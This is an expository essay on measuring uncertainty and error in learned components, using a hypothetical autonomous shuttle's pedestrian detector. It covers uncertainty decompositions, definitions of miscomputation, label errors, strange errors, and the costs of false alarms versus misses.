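Young expects practical ensembles to fall between these two extremes. Developers can make an ensemble more trustworthy by drawing its starting values from a distribution that reflects their actual beliefs and adjusting the training to match. But the results show that agreement among members isn't by itself evidence of knowledge. The members share their training images, their categories and often their model class, so they can easily make the same mistakes. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports from tests on two standard sets of images that measured epistemic uncertainty also changes with the capacity of the model.

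### A defence from the choice of loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the measures by explaining that each definition follows from a choice of loss. They think researchers therefore don't need to argue about which one is right. They start from what they call subjective risk, which is a kind of expected loss, not a risk of injury. Developers normally draw labels from the world and score the model's prediction against them. Alamri and colleagues instead draw labels from the model's prediction and score the true probability against those.

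With the squared loss, the average score across an ensemble splits into three parts:

expected loss = (mean prediction − true probability)² + variance among members + average of p(1 − p)

The second part corresponds to epistemic uncertainty and the third to aleatoric uncertainty. With logarithmic loss instead of squared loss, these two parts become exactly the mutual information and the average entropy. Other losses reproduce many other published measures, so some measures may appear to contradict each other because they are based on different losses.

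The remaining part is a bias, and it causes trouble for anyone who wants a warning. Suppose that a person is certainly in the shuttle's path, so the true probability is 1:

| Members' predictions | Bias | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most dangerous case because the shuttle is most likely to keep going, and almost all of the loss is bias. The detector can't report this bias because calculating it requires the true probability, as Alamri and colleagues acknowledge. Their account reconciles the two familiar measures but also shows what both leave out.

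They also find that whether disagreement counts as epistemic depends on what is treated as the model. If the shuttle's operator trains ten detectors and plans to install one at random, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about which detector she will get. If she installs all ten and averages their outputs, no choice remains, and the same quantity becomes part of the combined detector's entropy, which people conventionally call aleatoric. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases. Anyone who reports an epistemic figure therefore has to explain what they are treating as the model.

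### A defence from practice

An untidily defined distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can still be useful if the two measures give different information, but with the standard decomposition they often don't. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and others, which found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates across a wide range of methods. The supposedly aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is the classic use of an epistemic measure.

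Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, tried to avoid this by taking the two measures from different parts of a model. Their system, CREDENCE, classifies texts by first predicting simpler concepts. For a restaurant review, these are the quality of the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise level. Five small predictors estimate each concept, and the variance among their estimates is the epistemic measure. The aleatoric measure comes from a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree.

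On one set of restaurant reviews, a version with a mid-sized language model reached a rank correlation of 0.287 between epistemic uncertainty and wrong predictions. A comparable ensemble without the new design reached 0.189. The aleatoric measure had a correlation of 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best alternative. Mukherjee and colleagues then split the reviews at the median of each measure:

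| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Accuracy | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Automate |
| High | Low | 56.6% | Collect more training data |
| Low | High | 85.7% | Ask a person to review |
| High | High | 65.3% | Decline to answer |

The measures carry different information here. The system was much less accurate when epistemic uncertainty was high but somewhat more accurate when aleatoric uncertainty was high, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

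The aleatoric result is less impressive than it looks, because the model learned that output from the same kind of disagreement used to test it. Without that training, the correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.356. The result shows that a model can learn which reviews people will find unclear, but not that the uncertainty is irreducible. Annotators marked about half of the concept labels "unknown". When a review doesn't mention noise, for example, asking the reviewer would often supply the missing label.

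The epistemic correlation of 0.287 is modest by the study's own description, and it depended on the design of the ensemble. When all five predictors used the same dropout rate, the share of a network randomly switched off during training, the correlation fell to 0.198. With fifteen varied predictors, it rose to 0.312. This fits Young's warning that disagreement partly reflects the training procedure. The study still supports using the split to sort restaurant reviews, where a wrong output does little harm, but it leaves open whether a similar measure would identify a detector's dangerous misses.

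### Systems that can ask questions

For chatbots and other agents built on large language models, Kirchhof and colleagues recommend looking beyond the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user hasn't mentioned. Knowing more about films wouldn't settle which country the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask the user, and then the uncertainty looks epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it looks aleatoric again.

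According to a study that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google searches were ambiguous in some such way. The task can also be unclear. A user who pastes a contract into a chat may want a summary, a translation or a list of problems, and a chatbot could be very sure of its translation without knowing whether the user wants one.

Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study how agents can notice missing information, decide which questions to ask, and describe the remaining possibilities in words. They accept that the older terms are still useful during training, for example when developers choose which data to label.

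Their argument works against permanently labelling uncertainty as reducible or irreducible, though perhaps less well against the distinction itself. On Young's account, asking the user is another way to gather data, so the uncertainty is reducible only if the system can ask. This account works for the film example. It is harder to apply to agents in general, because they can search, ask questions, run programs or try things out, and nobody can list in advance everything they might learn. It is easier to apply to a detector with one camera and a fixed task.

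### What evidence would show that a measure tracks danger?

Developers can quantify the uncertainty of a prediction if they choose a set of candidate models, a weight for each, and a loss. To calculate how much of the uncertainty is reducible, they also need to specify how they would collect more data. Given these assumptions, the calculation can be exact, as it is in Young's construction, where the prior probability of the hidden coin is known to be one half. For a detector on a real street, nobody knows the corresponding probabilities, and the ensemble is a rough substitute for them. None of these numbers accounts for the fallen tree, because it wasn't among the possibilities considered.

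This makes it hard to test a measure directly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that there is no true value of epistemic uncertainty to compare an estimate with, so it checks for three properties that most researchers expect. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as examples accumulate and be highest far from them, and aleatoric uncertainty should dominate where the categories overlap. Young's construction violates the first of these. The paper's own method violates the second on two test problems, where it gives low epistemic uncertainty far from the examples. The paper suggests that this could be useful in a search for new molecules that should stay close to known ones. A shuttle that relied on such a method could keep driving in untested conditions because its estimated uncertainty was low.

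A more useful test for safety is whether the uncertainty measure is high when the detector misses someone. Suppose engineers stage 10,000 encounters with dummies, 200 of them in fog, and the detector misses 100. They flag the 500 images with the highest uncertainty. If the measure were unrelated to the misses, they would expect those images to include about 5 of the 100 misses.

| | Encounters | Misses | Misses flagged | Misses not flagged |
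|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,800 | 85 | 79 | 6 |
| Fog | 200 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

In these invented results, the uncertainty measure flags 80% of the detector's misses overall, which would look excellent in a summary. In fog, however, it flags only 1 in 15 misses, and the detector misses 7% of the people there without signalling high uncertainty. The engineers would learn this only by testing in fog and reporting those results separately.

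They should also weight each miss by the injury it could cause, and compare the uncertainty measure with something simpler. If an inexpensive fog sensor or the detector's ordinary output identifies the same dangerous misses, there is little reason to maintain an ensemble of ten detectors or to argue about whether their disagreement is epistemic.

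## When is a learned component in error?

An error rate measures how often a component's output departs from a standard, and for learned components that standard is often vague or disputed. The engineers who staged encounters with dummies could count the invented detector's misses because they had placed the dummies themselves. On a real street, someone first has to decide what the detector should have reported.

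### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers often explain a failure as the end of a chain. A fault, such as a bad line of code, puts the system into an erroneous state, and that state leads to a failure. "Error" here means only the erroneous state, which is narrower than the everyday sense. Engineers can break the chain by removing faults or by stopping errors from becoming failures.

Suppose the hypothetical shuttle's computer calculates its braking distance by multiplying its average speed while braking by the time it takes to stop. If the shuttle brakes from 8 metres per second, its average speed is 4 metres per second and it stops in 2.5 seconds, so the distance is 4 × 2.5 = 10 metres. If a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, the computer would get 6.5 metres and brake too late. From 5.2 metres per second, with equally hard braking, both formulas give 4.2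 metres, so a test at that speed would miss the fault.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) adapts the chain to learned components. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the model with an "insufficiency", and certain inputs, called "triggering conditions", expose it.

| | Programming bug | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A plus sign | Too few training images of people under umbrellas |
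| Trigger | Braking from 8 metres per second | A person under an umbrella |
| Error | 6.5 metres in memory | An output of 0.2, below the threshold for "person" |
| Failure | The shuttle brakes too late | The shuttle doesn't brake |

Anyone who knows the formula can point to the plus sign, but the fault in the second column is harder to identify. The detector's code may contain no bug, and the computer may run the model exactly as built. The fault could be the missing images, a loss function that penalised misses too lightly, or a requirement that didn't mention umbrellas. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) adopts a definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a bad state, so people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about which cause was the fault.

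Programmers can check conventional code against a specification written beforehand. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a learned model has no such specification of its own, because its function emerges from training. They treat the training examples, the training program and the resulting model as one system, and count defects in the examples or the training program as design errors. This identifies where the fault lies, but someone still has to specify what the whole system was supposed to do.

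### Was "Mordor" an error?

In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also translated the Russian foreign minister's name as "sad little horse". The system had picked up language that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) has an imaginary class discuss whether this was an error.

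The class starts from the classification of errors that Fresco and Primiero (2013) proposed for conventional computing in *Miscomputation*. A slip is a typo or similar, a failure is a sound idea badly encoded, and a mistake is a flaw in the thinking behind the specification. Hardware can also break down. "Mordor" was neither a typo nor a breakdown, so whether it was an error depends on what Google had specified. One pupil says the translator simply followed its learning algorithm. Another doubts that Google's specification was to train a network on whatever Ukrainians wrote online. A third suggests the specification was "do a good and accurate translation", which the first dismisses as a marketing slogan.

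The class also considers judging the case by what Google had to do to fix it. On this view, the programmers made a mistake if Google had to change the algorithm, but not if it only had to remove some offending text, because then the training data were a bad input. A pupil rightly finds this strange, since the translation was the same either way. The fix may help to locate the fault, but it can't determine whether the output was wrong.

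Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, objects to calling design errors miscomputations. In his view, a programmer's error can't make a machine miscompute if the machine is physically working correctly. "Mordor" would then be a bad result of a correct computation.

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of malfunction. An object dysfunctions if it does its job worse than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable side effect, like an oven that scorches the floor. They argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction, because every copy follows the same code. If a programmer writes x + y instead of x × y, every copy adds correctly, and the error is in the design.

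On this account, no copy of the translator malfunctioned. But Floridi and colleagues say that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, when comparable software could do the same job without the side effect. A rival translator that did not alter "Russia" might show that this one misfunctioned in that sense, although a wrong word seems more like a job done badly than a side effect. The standard can also rise over time. They expect people to call pollution from cars a misfunction once clean cars are widely available at a similar cost. By the same reasoning, failing to detect a pedestrian at dusk could become a misfunction once heat sensors are cheap.

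Much of this dispute is about which specification to use:

| Specification | Was "Mordor" an error? |
|---|---|
| Run the training procedure as written | No |
| Use words as some of the training texts use them | No |
| Express in Russian what the Ukrainian writer meant | Yes, unless the writer meant the insult |

Only the third specification is very useful for safety. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a mistranslated label is harmed even if the translator reproduced its training texts faithfully. However, the third specification is also the hardest to write down. One of Petricek's pupils notes that people may discover a specification is incomplete only when they see an unexpected output.

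### Labels are not the truth

In practice, developers often use labelled examples as the standard and count an output as wrong if it differs from the label. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, apply categories from survey research to the data behind machine learning. Three of them help to explain how labels go wrong:

- **Validity error.** The label measures something other than what the developers want to know. For example, they might label images cheaply by recording whether a human driver braked. This is only a proxy for whether she should have braked, and if she was looking at her phone, the label may say that the path was clear.
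- **Measurement error.** The recorded value differs from the true one, as when an annotator overlooks a person in dark clothes.
- **Processing error.** Someone damages the data while handling them, perhaps by attaching each label to the next image in the file.

Careful annotators can also disagree. If a woman has one foot off the kerb, two of three annotators might say that she isn't yet in the shuttle's path. The majority vote is then "clear", and a detector that reports her is marked as giving a false alarm. More annotators would make the vote more stable, but they wouldn't settle what "in the path" should mean. The polemical essay *How a Machine Learns and Fails* complains more broadly that institutions often build training sets with cheap labour and outdated categories. Careful annotators can't correct those categories if they are required to use them.

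Label errors can hide the detector's own errors. Suppose that 1,000 test images show a person in the path, but the annotators overlook 20 of these people:

| | Labelled "person" | Overlooked by annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the path | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| People the detector misses | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The measured miss rate is 10 in 980, or about 1%, but the true rate is 2.5%. The engineers count 15 misses as correct outputs, and they count the detector's five successes on the overlooked people as false alarms.

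### Random and systematic error

The measured rate in this example is too low because the annotators and the detector do poorly on the same images. The label error is therefore systematic, meaning that it recurs under the same conditions and shifts the result in the same direction. Random errors vary from case to case with no such pattern. If the annotators had overlooked 20 people at random, the measured miss rate would probably have stayed close to 2.5%.

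Random label errors can still distort the measured miss rate when the thing to be detected is rare. The hypothetical shuttle makes a million decisions a year, and a person is present in 100 of them. If annotators wrongly label one clear image in 10,000 as "person", they add about 100 false "person" labels to the 100 real ones. The detector correctly reports a clear path in nearly all of the mislabelled images, but each correct report counts as a miss. Its measured miss rate would therefore be about 50%, although its true rate is 1%.

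The distinction also matters for the detector's outputs. Suppose the detector misses people in 20% of single images, and the shuttle stops if the detector reports a person in any of five successive images. If the misses are independent, the detector overlooks a person in all five images about once in 3,000 encounters (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they depend entirely on something that stays the same across the images, such as the person's coat, it does so once in five encounters. The error rate per image is the same in both cases. Burton therefore suggests that requirements can limit not only the average error rate but also the number of successive errors and how errors are distributed across types of input.

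Puts and colleagues expect most errors in a training set to bias the model's results on new data. A trained detector that always gives the same output for the same image will also repeat any mistake it makes on that image. Its errors may look random to passengers only because they can't see what the difficult images have in common.

### Four causes of a wrong prediction

To repair a wrong output, developers need to know why it occurred. In *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, Meek (2016) proves that every prediction error has at least one of four causes, assuming a target function exists. A target function is a rule that gives the correct label for every possible input.

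1. **Mislabelling.** A training label disagrees with the target function, and the model has learned the wrong label.
2. **Representation.** No function that the method can learn fits all the correctly labelled examples. The inputs may lack the necessary information, such as the depth that distinguishes a person from a poster, or the class of functions may be too simple.
3. **Learner.** A suitable function exists, but training doesn't select it. The search may stop too early, or the loss function may favour another function, for example because it penalises complicated ones.
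4. **Boundary.** The model is wrong about a new case, but would be right if developers added that case to the training set with its correct label.

The proof is by elimination. Suppose the model is wrong about one of its training examples. If any training label is wrong, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right, there is a learner error if some learnable function fits them all, and a representation error if none does. If the model is wrong only about a new case, developers can add that case, correctly labelled, and train again. If the new model fits all the examples, the original error was a boundary error. Otherwise, the new model is wrong about one of its training examples, and the first part of the argument applies.

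Some of these checks are easy to automate. Developers can test for boundary errors by retraining, and they can rule out learner errors by choosing a method that fits the examples whenever it can, although such a method may do worse on new cases. However, no program can in general distinguish mislabelling from poor representation, so a person has to inspect the examples. If two images have the same representation in the model but different labels, one label may be wrong, or the model may lack a feature that separates them.

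Delseny and colleagues describe a related division from machine-learning theory, where "error" means a distance between functions. Approximation error is the distance between the target and the best function in the chosen class, estimation error comes from limited training data, and optimisation error from an imperfect search. This division has no separate category for label mistakes, so Meek's is more useful for examining a particular wrong prediction.

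Meek's categories are less informative for very flexible models, which can memorise almost any image. Adding an image of one missed pedestrian in fog to the training data might correct the output for that image, so the miss would count as a boundary error, but the detector could still miss the next person in fog. The proof also doesn't help when nobody has settled the target function. For the woman with one foot off the kerb, the developers have to decide the right answer before they can look for a cause.

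An output can also be correct for a bad reason. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because snow often appeared in its training images of wolves. They call this an error of justification. An ordinary error rate counts only wrong outputs, so it doesn't include this error until the classifier is tested on an image such as a dog in the snow.

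### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that it is a mistake to trust a model and a human expert equally just because they make equally many errors. They call an error strange if its cause is something people wouldn't notice or would consider irrelevant, and its result would strike them as radically wrong. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% probability. Unaltered photographs can cause strange errors too.

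Rathkopf and Heinrichs use a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. A mistake like that casts doubt on whether he knows what a cube is. They conclude that the number of errors isn't enough to determine how far a judgement is justified. People can usually ignore the nature of human errors because they make similar errors themselves and know roughly what to expect. They don't have this background knowledge about a model.

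The best reply comes from one of their own examples. An oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and a medical AI judges 990 correctly, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If both records cover the same 1,000 patients, the two disagree most often when they never err on the same patient. That gives 60 disagreements, and the AI is right in 50 of them. Any overlap between their errors raises the proportion of disagreements in which the AI is right, so it is right in at least five out of six, however strange its errors are. A hospital that always followed the oncologist would make 40 more wrong decisions than one that always followed the AI.

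Someone who accepts this reply can still care about how severe the errors are. If each of the oncologist's 50 errors had a 2% chance of killing the patient and each of the AI's 10 errors had a 20% chance, the AI would cause two expected deaths and the oncologist one. But that difference comes from the severity of the errors, and a common human error can be as deadly as a strange one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs acknowledge that rejecting strange models would probably mean giving up some accurate ones, and that this is hard to justify when accuracy matters more.

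The reply works for patients like those already tested. It is weaker when conditions change, because the old error count may no longer apply and nobody can easily guess where the new errors will occur. People also find it harder to protect themselves against strange errors. A pedestrian knows that drivers may overlook her at night, so she can wear a light coat, but she has no reason to suspect that a detector might miss her in front of a striped awning.

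Strange errors are sometimes easier to catch, since a doctor who sees an absurd diagnosis is likely to question it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt that errors can be radical when there are only two possible answers. The shuttle's detector can output only "person" or "clear", so the mistake wouldn't look absurd from the output alone, although missing a person in broad daylight would surely strike most people as absurd.

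### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. Some people use "type III error" for the right answer to the wrong problem. Suppose a child on the kerb is about to run after a ball. The shuttle's detector correctly reports that nobody is in the path, and a second later the shuttle hits her. The developers asked who was in the path, but they needed to know who might be there before the shuttle could stop.

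Suppose this happens with five people a year, whom the earlier figures left out, and one in ten is seriously injured. That adds 0.5 serious injuries a year, five times as many as the detector's misses cause, even though every output is correct. A larger test set wouldn't reveal the problem if annotators labelled it by answering the same question. To find it, the engineers would have to compare the question with the ways people get hurt.

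### Tasks without an agreed answer

A detector has two possible outputs, and people can usually agree on which is right. General-purpose models write and draw in response to open-ended requests, for which many outputs may be acceptable. Buda and colleagues ran 64 tests between August 2024 and May 2025 on Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used versions of OpenAI's DALL-E 3. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, they got realistic pictures of varied people. When they asked for a person holding a knife, the examples they published showed male cartoon characters without knives, including a tomato. Adding "in the kitchen" to the knife request produced realistic people with knives.

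They suspect that automatic measures against violent or racially biased images caused the change. If so, whether the cartoons were errors depends on whose standard applies. The user asked for a knife and didn't get one, which Buda and colleagues call an instruction miscomputation. They also call the cartoons implementation miscomputations, meaning outputs that carry out the designer's intentions badly. But a designer who mainly wanted to avoid violent pictures might consider a harmless tomato a success.

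Even the designer's standard can be ambiguous. Buda and colleagues compare outputs with the real world when they assess accuracy and with an ideal, unbiased distribution when they assess fairness. The two standards can conflict, for example when most people in an occupation are men. Fairness in this sense is also a property of a set of pictures, so one picture of a man isn't an error. Four pictures of men aren't strong evidence of unfairness either, because a generator that is equally likely to show a man or a woman has a 1 in 16 chance of producing four men in a row.

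The tests were informal, and newer generators may handle this request better. Their output would still have to be judged against a standard, and the same problem arises with text. If a chatbot summarises a hospital letter and leaves out an allergy, the summary may be fine for a relative who wants to know when the patient is coming home, but it could be dangerous for an anaesthetist. No single list of correct summaries would suit both readers, so the error rate a developer reports depends on which reader they chose.

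### What an error rate has to specify

Burton expresses a safety requirement as a contract: whenever an input meets certain assumptions, the output must satisfy certain guarantees. The measured failure rate is then

inputs that meet the assumptions but violate the guarantees / all inputs that meet the assumptions

"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for this calculation. Burton would also specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misses it can tolerate before it acts unsafely. Different hazards may need different guarantees, and designers have to balance the guarantee against missing people with the risk of needless stops.

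These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose the hypothetical shuttle's log contains 100 encounters with 50 images each. The detector gets 400 of the 5,000 images wrong. It reports two people too late for the shuttle to stop and never reports a third, who is crouching. Only one other person in the log is crouching.

| What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A wrong output for an image | 8% |
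| Never reporting the person | 1% |
| Reporting the person too late or never | 3% |
| Never reporting the person, if the assumptions exclude people who crouch | 0% |

The third row is closest to what the town needs to know, because a late report can be as dangerous as none. Its figure is only an estimate of the rate in use, because the logged encounters may not be representative.

The 0% in the last row is arithmetically correct, but the operator got it by excluding the one person the detector never reported. Excluding people who crouch would be reasonable only if something other than the detector, such as a fence or an attendant, kept them out of the shuttle's way.

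## How should false alarms and misses be balanced?

A single error rate also doesn't distinguish between two mistakes that hurt different people. A false alarm from the hypothetical shuttle's detector makes the shuttle brake unnecessarily and jolt its passengers, while a pedestrian may get hurt if the detector misses them. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so developers have to choose a balance.

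### Type I and type II errors

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error is keeping one that is false. Which mistake gets which label therefore depends on the starting assumption:

| Null hypothesis | Stopping for nobody | Driving on with a person in the path |
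|---|---|---|
| "The path is clear" | Type I | Type II |
| "A person is in the path" | Type II | Type I |

People usually assume the first row, but a cautious designer could choose the second and let the shuttle move only when the evidence rules a person out. The labels are easy to mix up. Jacobs equates type I errors in climate science with overestimating an effect, then gives underestimated sea-level rise as an example of one. The Stanford entry *Risk* says that people who discuss risk mostly agree on which effect they are looking for, so the labels seldom cause disputes. "False alarm" and "miss" are still clearer, because they refer to the danger itself. (A type III error, the right answer to the wrong problem, is neither.)

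The choice of null hypothesis can matter in practice, because scientists generally take more care to avoid type I errors, in which they announce effects that aren't there. The Stanford entry points out that this priority would be wrong for an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect, because it is better to delay the flight and find nothing than to take off with a bad engine.

### Why most of the alarms are false

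With a 1% miss rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the invented detector misses 1 person a year and causes about 5,000 needless stops, or 14 a day. It correctly reports the other 99 people in the shuttle's path, so the share of its alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

Most of the detector's alarms can be false even though it catches 99% of people, because the danger is rare. Ignoring that rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. Jacobs repeats a more extreme example, in which an algorithm classifies 99% of terrorists and 99% of everyone else correctly. If one person in a million is a terrorist, it flags more than 10,000 innocent people for each terrorist it finds.

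Catching more people would barely change the share of the shuttle's alarms that are real. Even with no misses, only 100 of about 5,100 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of what it is now.

Accuracy is no better a guide, because a detector that never raises an alarm scores 99.99%, compared with about 99.5% for this one. Fifty needless stops for each person detected may be worthwhile, depending on the consequences of a stop.

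### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that a person is in the path, c_false the cost of a needless stop, and c_miss the cost of driving on when someone is there. The expected costs of the two actions are

stopping: (1 − p) × c_false

driving on: p × c_miss

The shuttle should stop when driving on has the higher expected cost, that is, when p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_false. Collecting the terms in p gives

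p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

The threshold for stopping depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If both are equally bad, the shuttle should stop when p is above 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, and if it is 100,000 times as bad, about 0.001%. A designer who set the threshold at 95% would be treating a needless stop as 19 times as bad as a miss.

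The rule requires a probability that is correct on the road, and the detector's output may not be. Suppose developers train the detector on equal numbers of images with and without people because real encounters are rare. If it outputs 0.9 for an image, and that is correct for the training mix, the odds of a person are 9 to 1. The odds before seeing the image were 1 to 1 in training, so the image multiplies them by nine. On the road, they start at 1 to 9,999, and the same image raises them to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the shuttle should keep going despite the output of 0.9. Most people would find that alarming, which may mean they consider a miss much more than 1,000 times as bad.

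### Two settings of the same detector

Suppose the developers lower the threshold, so that the detector misses only 0.2% of people but raises false alarms 2% of the time. Each false alarm has a loss of 1 in the table.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a year | 1 | 0.2 |
| False alarms a year | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 6,000 | 20,200 |
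| Total cost if a miss costs 100,000 | 105,000 | 40,000 |

The second setting adds 15,000 false alarms and prevents 0.8 misses, so it is better if a miss is more than about 15,000 / 0.8 = 18,750 times as bad as a false alarm.

If a serious injury is valued at £200,000, the town's invented figure from earlier, a miss costs £20,000 on average, because one in ten causes such an injury. If a needless stop costs £1 in lost time, the second setting is slightly cheaper, at £24,000 a year compared with £25,000, but if a stop costs £1.10, the first is cheaper. Nobody could estimate the cost of a short delay to the nearest ten pence, so this calculation doesn't settle the choice. A limit of 0.05 serious injuries a year would favour the second setting, as long as needless stops hurt nobody.

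### How false alarms cause harm

Needless stops can hurt people, though, because a standing passenger may fall or a driver behind may hit the shuttle. The second setting prevents 0.08 serious injuries a year from misses (0.8 × 10%) but adds 15,000 stops. If more than about one needless stop in 187,500 causes a serious injury, the second setting injures more people than the first. At a rate of one in 100,000, the second setting would seriously injure 0.22 people a year and the first 0.15. The operator would need many years of records to measure such a low rate.

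Precautions against false alarms can be dangerous too. Uber's software delayed emergency braking by one second to guard against false alarms, and in the Tempe crash this delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained once the software had detected the emergency.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Jacobs describes a siren that wrongly warned the residents of Umatilla, Oregon, of a chemical spill in 2000. Many fled or took shelter, and an official said afterwards that people might not heed the sirens next time. In Hawaii, 38 minutes passed before people learned that an incoming-missile alert was false. Jacobs also cites a Ponemon Institute study in which companies spent an average of 21,000 hours a year on false security alerts, at a cost of about $1.3 million. Those hours are roughly the work of ten full-time employees, who could have been looking for real attacks.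 These examples show disruption and wasted effort, but they don't measure how often false alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

Even a modest effect of this kind could reverse the choice between the shuttle's settings. Suppose the detector only alerts an attendant, who decides whether to brake. She gets 14 alerts a day under the first setting and 55 under the second, more sensitive one, where only one alert in 200 is real. If she dismisses 1% of the real alerts under the first setting and 5% under the second, the shuttle fails to stop for about 5 people a year under the second setting, compared with about 2 under the first.

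### Equal scores with different mistakes

Developers often compare models by a single score, which can set the balance between false alarms and misses without anyone discussing it. Jacobs showed this in an early simulation from 2018, based on a project at ProRail, the company that manages the Dutch railway network. ProRail was testing cameras that register passing freight trains, so that firefighters would know which wagons carried hazardous goods in an accident. The simulation tested methods for finding faulty registrations.

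The camera system wasn't ready to supply data, so Jacobs generated records of 5,000 trains with up to 20 wagons each and corrupted about 5% of them, for example by changing a train's recorded length. Two standard methods then searched for unusual records, using only each train's length and number of wagons. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal records, while the local outlier factor (LOF) compares each record with its nearest neighbours.

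Both methods scored 0.84 on a version of the AUC that, for yes-or-no outputs, averages the share of corrupted records flagged and the share of sound records passed. However, the SVM raised 165 false alarms and missed about 70 corrupted records, while LOF raised 95 and missed about 75. LOF is the better choice unless a missed record is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

Jacobs also tuned the SVM to do as well as possible on three different scores. Converted from rounded percentages, the results were:

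| Score used for tuning | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 165 | 70 |
| F1, which ignores sound records that the method passes | 45 | 85 |
| Accuracy | about 0 | 185 |

Tuning for accuracy produced a detector that missed three quarters of the corrupted records, which is close to never raising an alarm. Choosing AUC over F1 prevented 15 misses but added 120 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who picked AUC out of habit would have made that judgement unknowingly.

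The records were artificial, and Jacobs didn't test the differences for statistical significance, so a gap of five misses may be due to chance. Three handwritten rules beat both methods, with almost no false alarms and about 40 misses, but they matched how Jacobs had generated the trains. The simulation suggests that methods with similar scores can make different errors, but it is weaker evidence that either method suits real railways.

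Jacobs proposes weighting the two errors by their consequences, and using a range of weights when nobody knows the exact weights. If everyone in the shuttle's town agrees that a miss is between 30,000 and 200,000 times as bad as a needless stop, they don't need to agree on an exact figure, because the second setting is better throughout that range.

### Is the choice of threshold a value judgement?

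*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgements. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

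Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. If they are given the probability that the batch is free of active virus, each can decide whether to use it by considering how bad each kind of mistake would be.

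Rudner had anticipated this reply and said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

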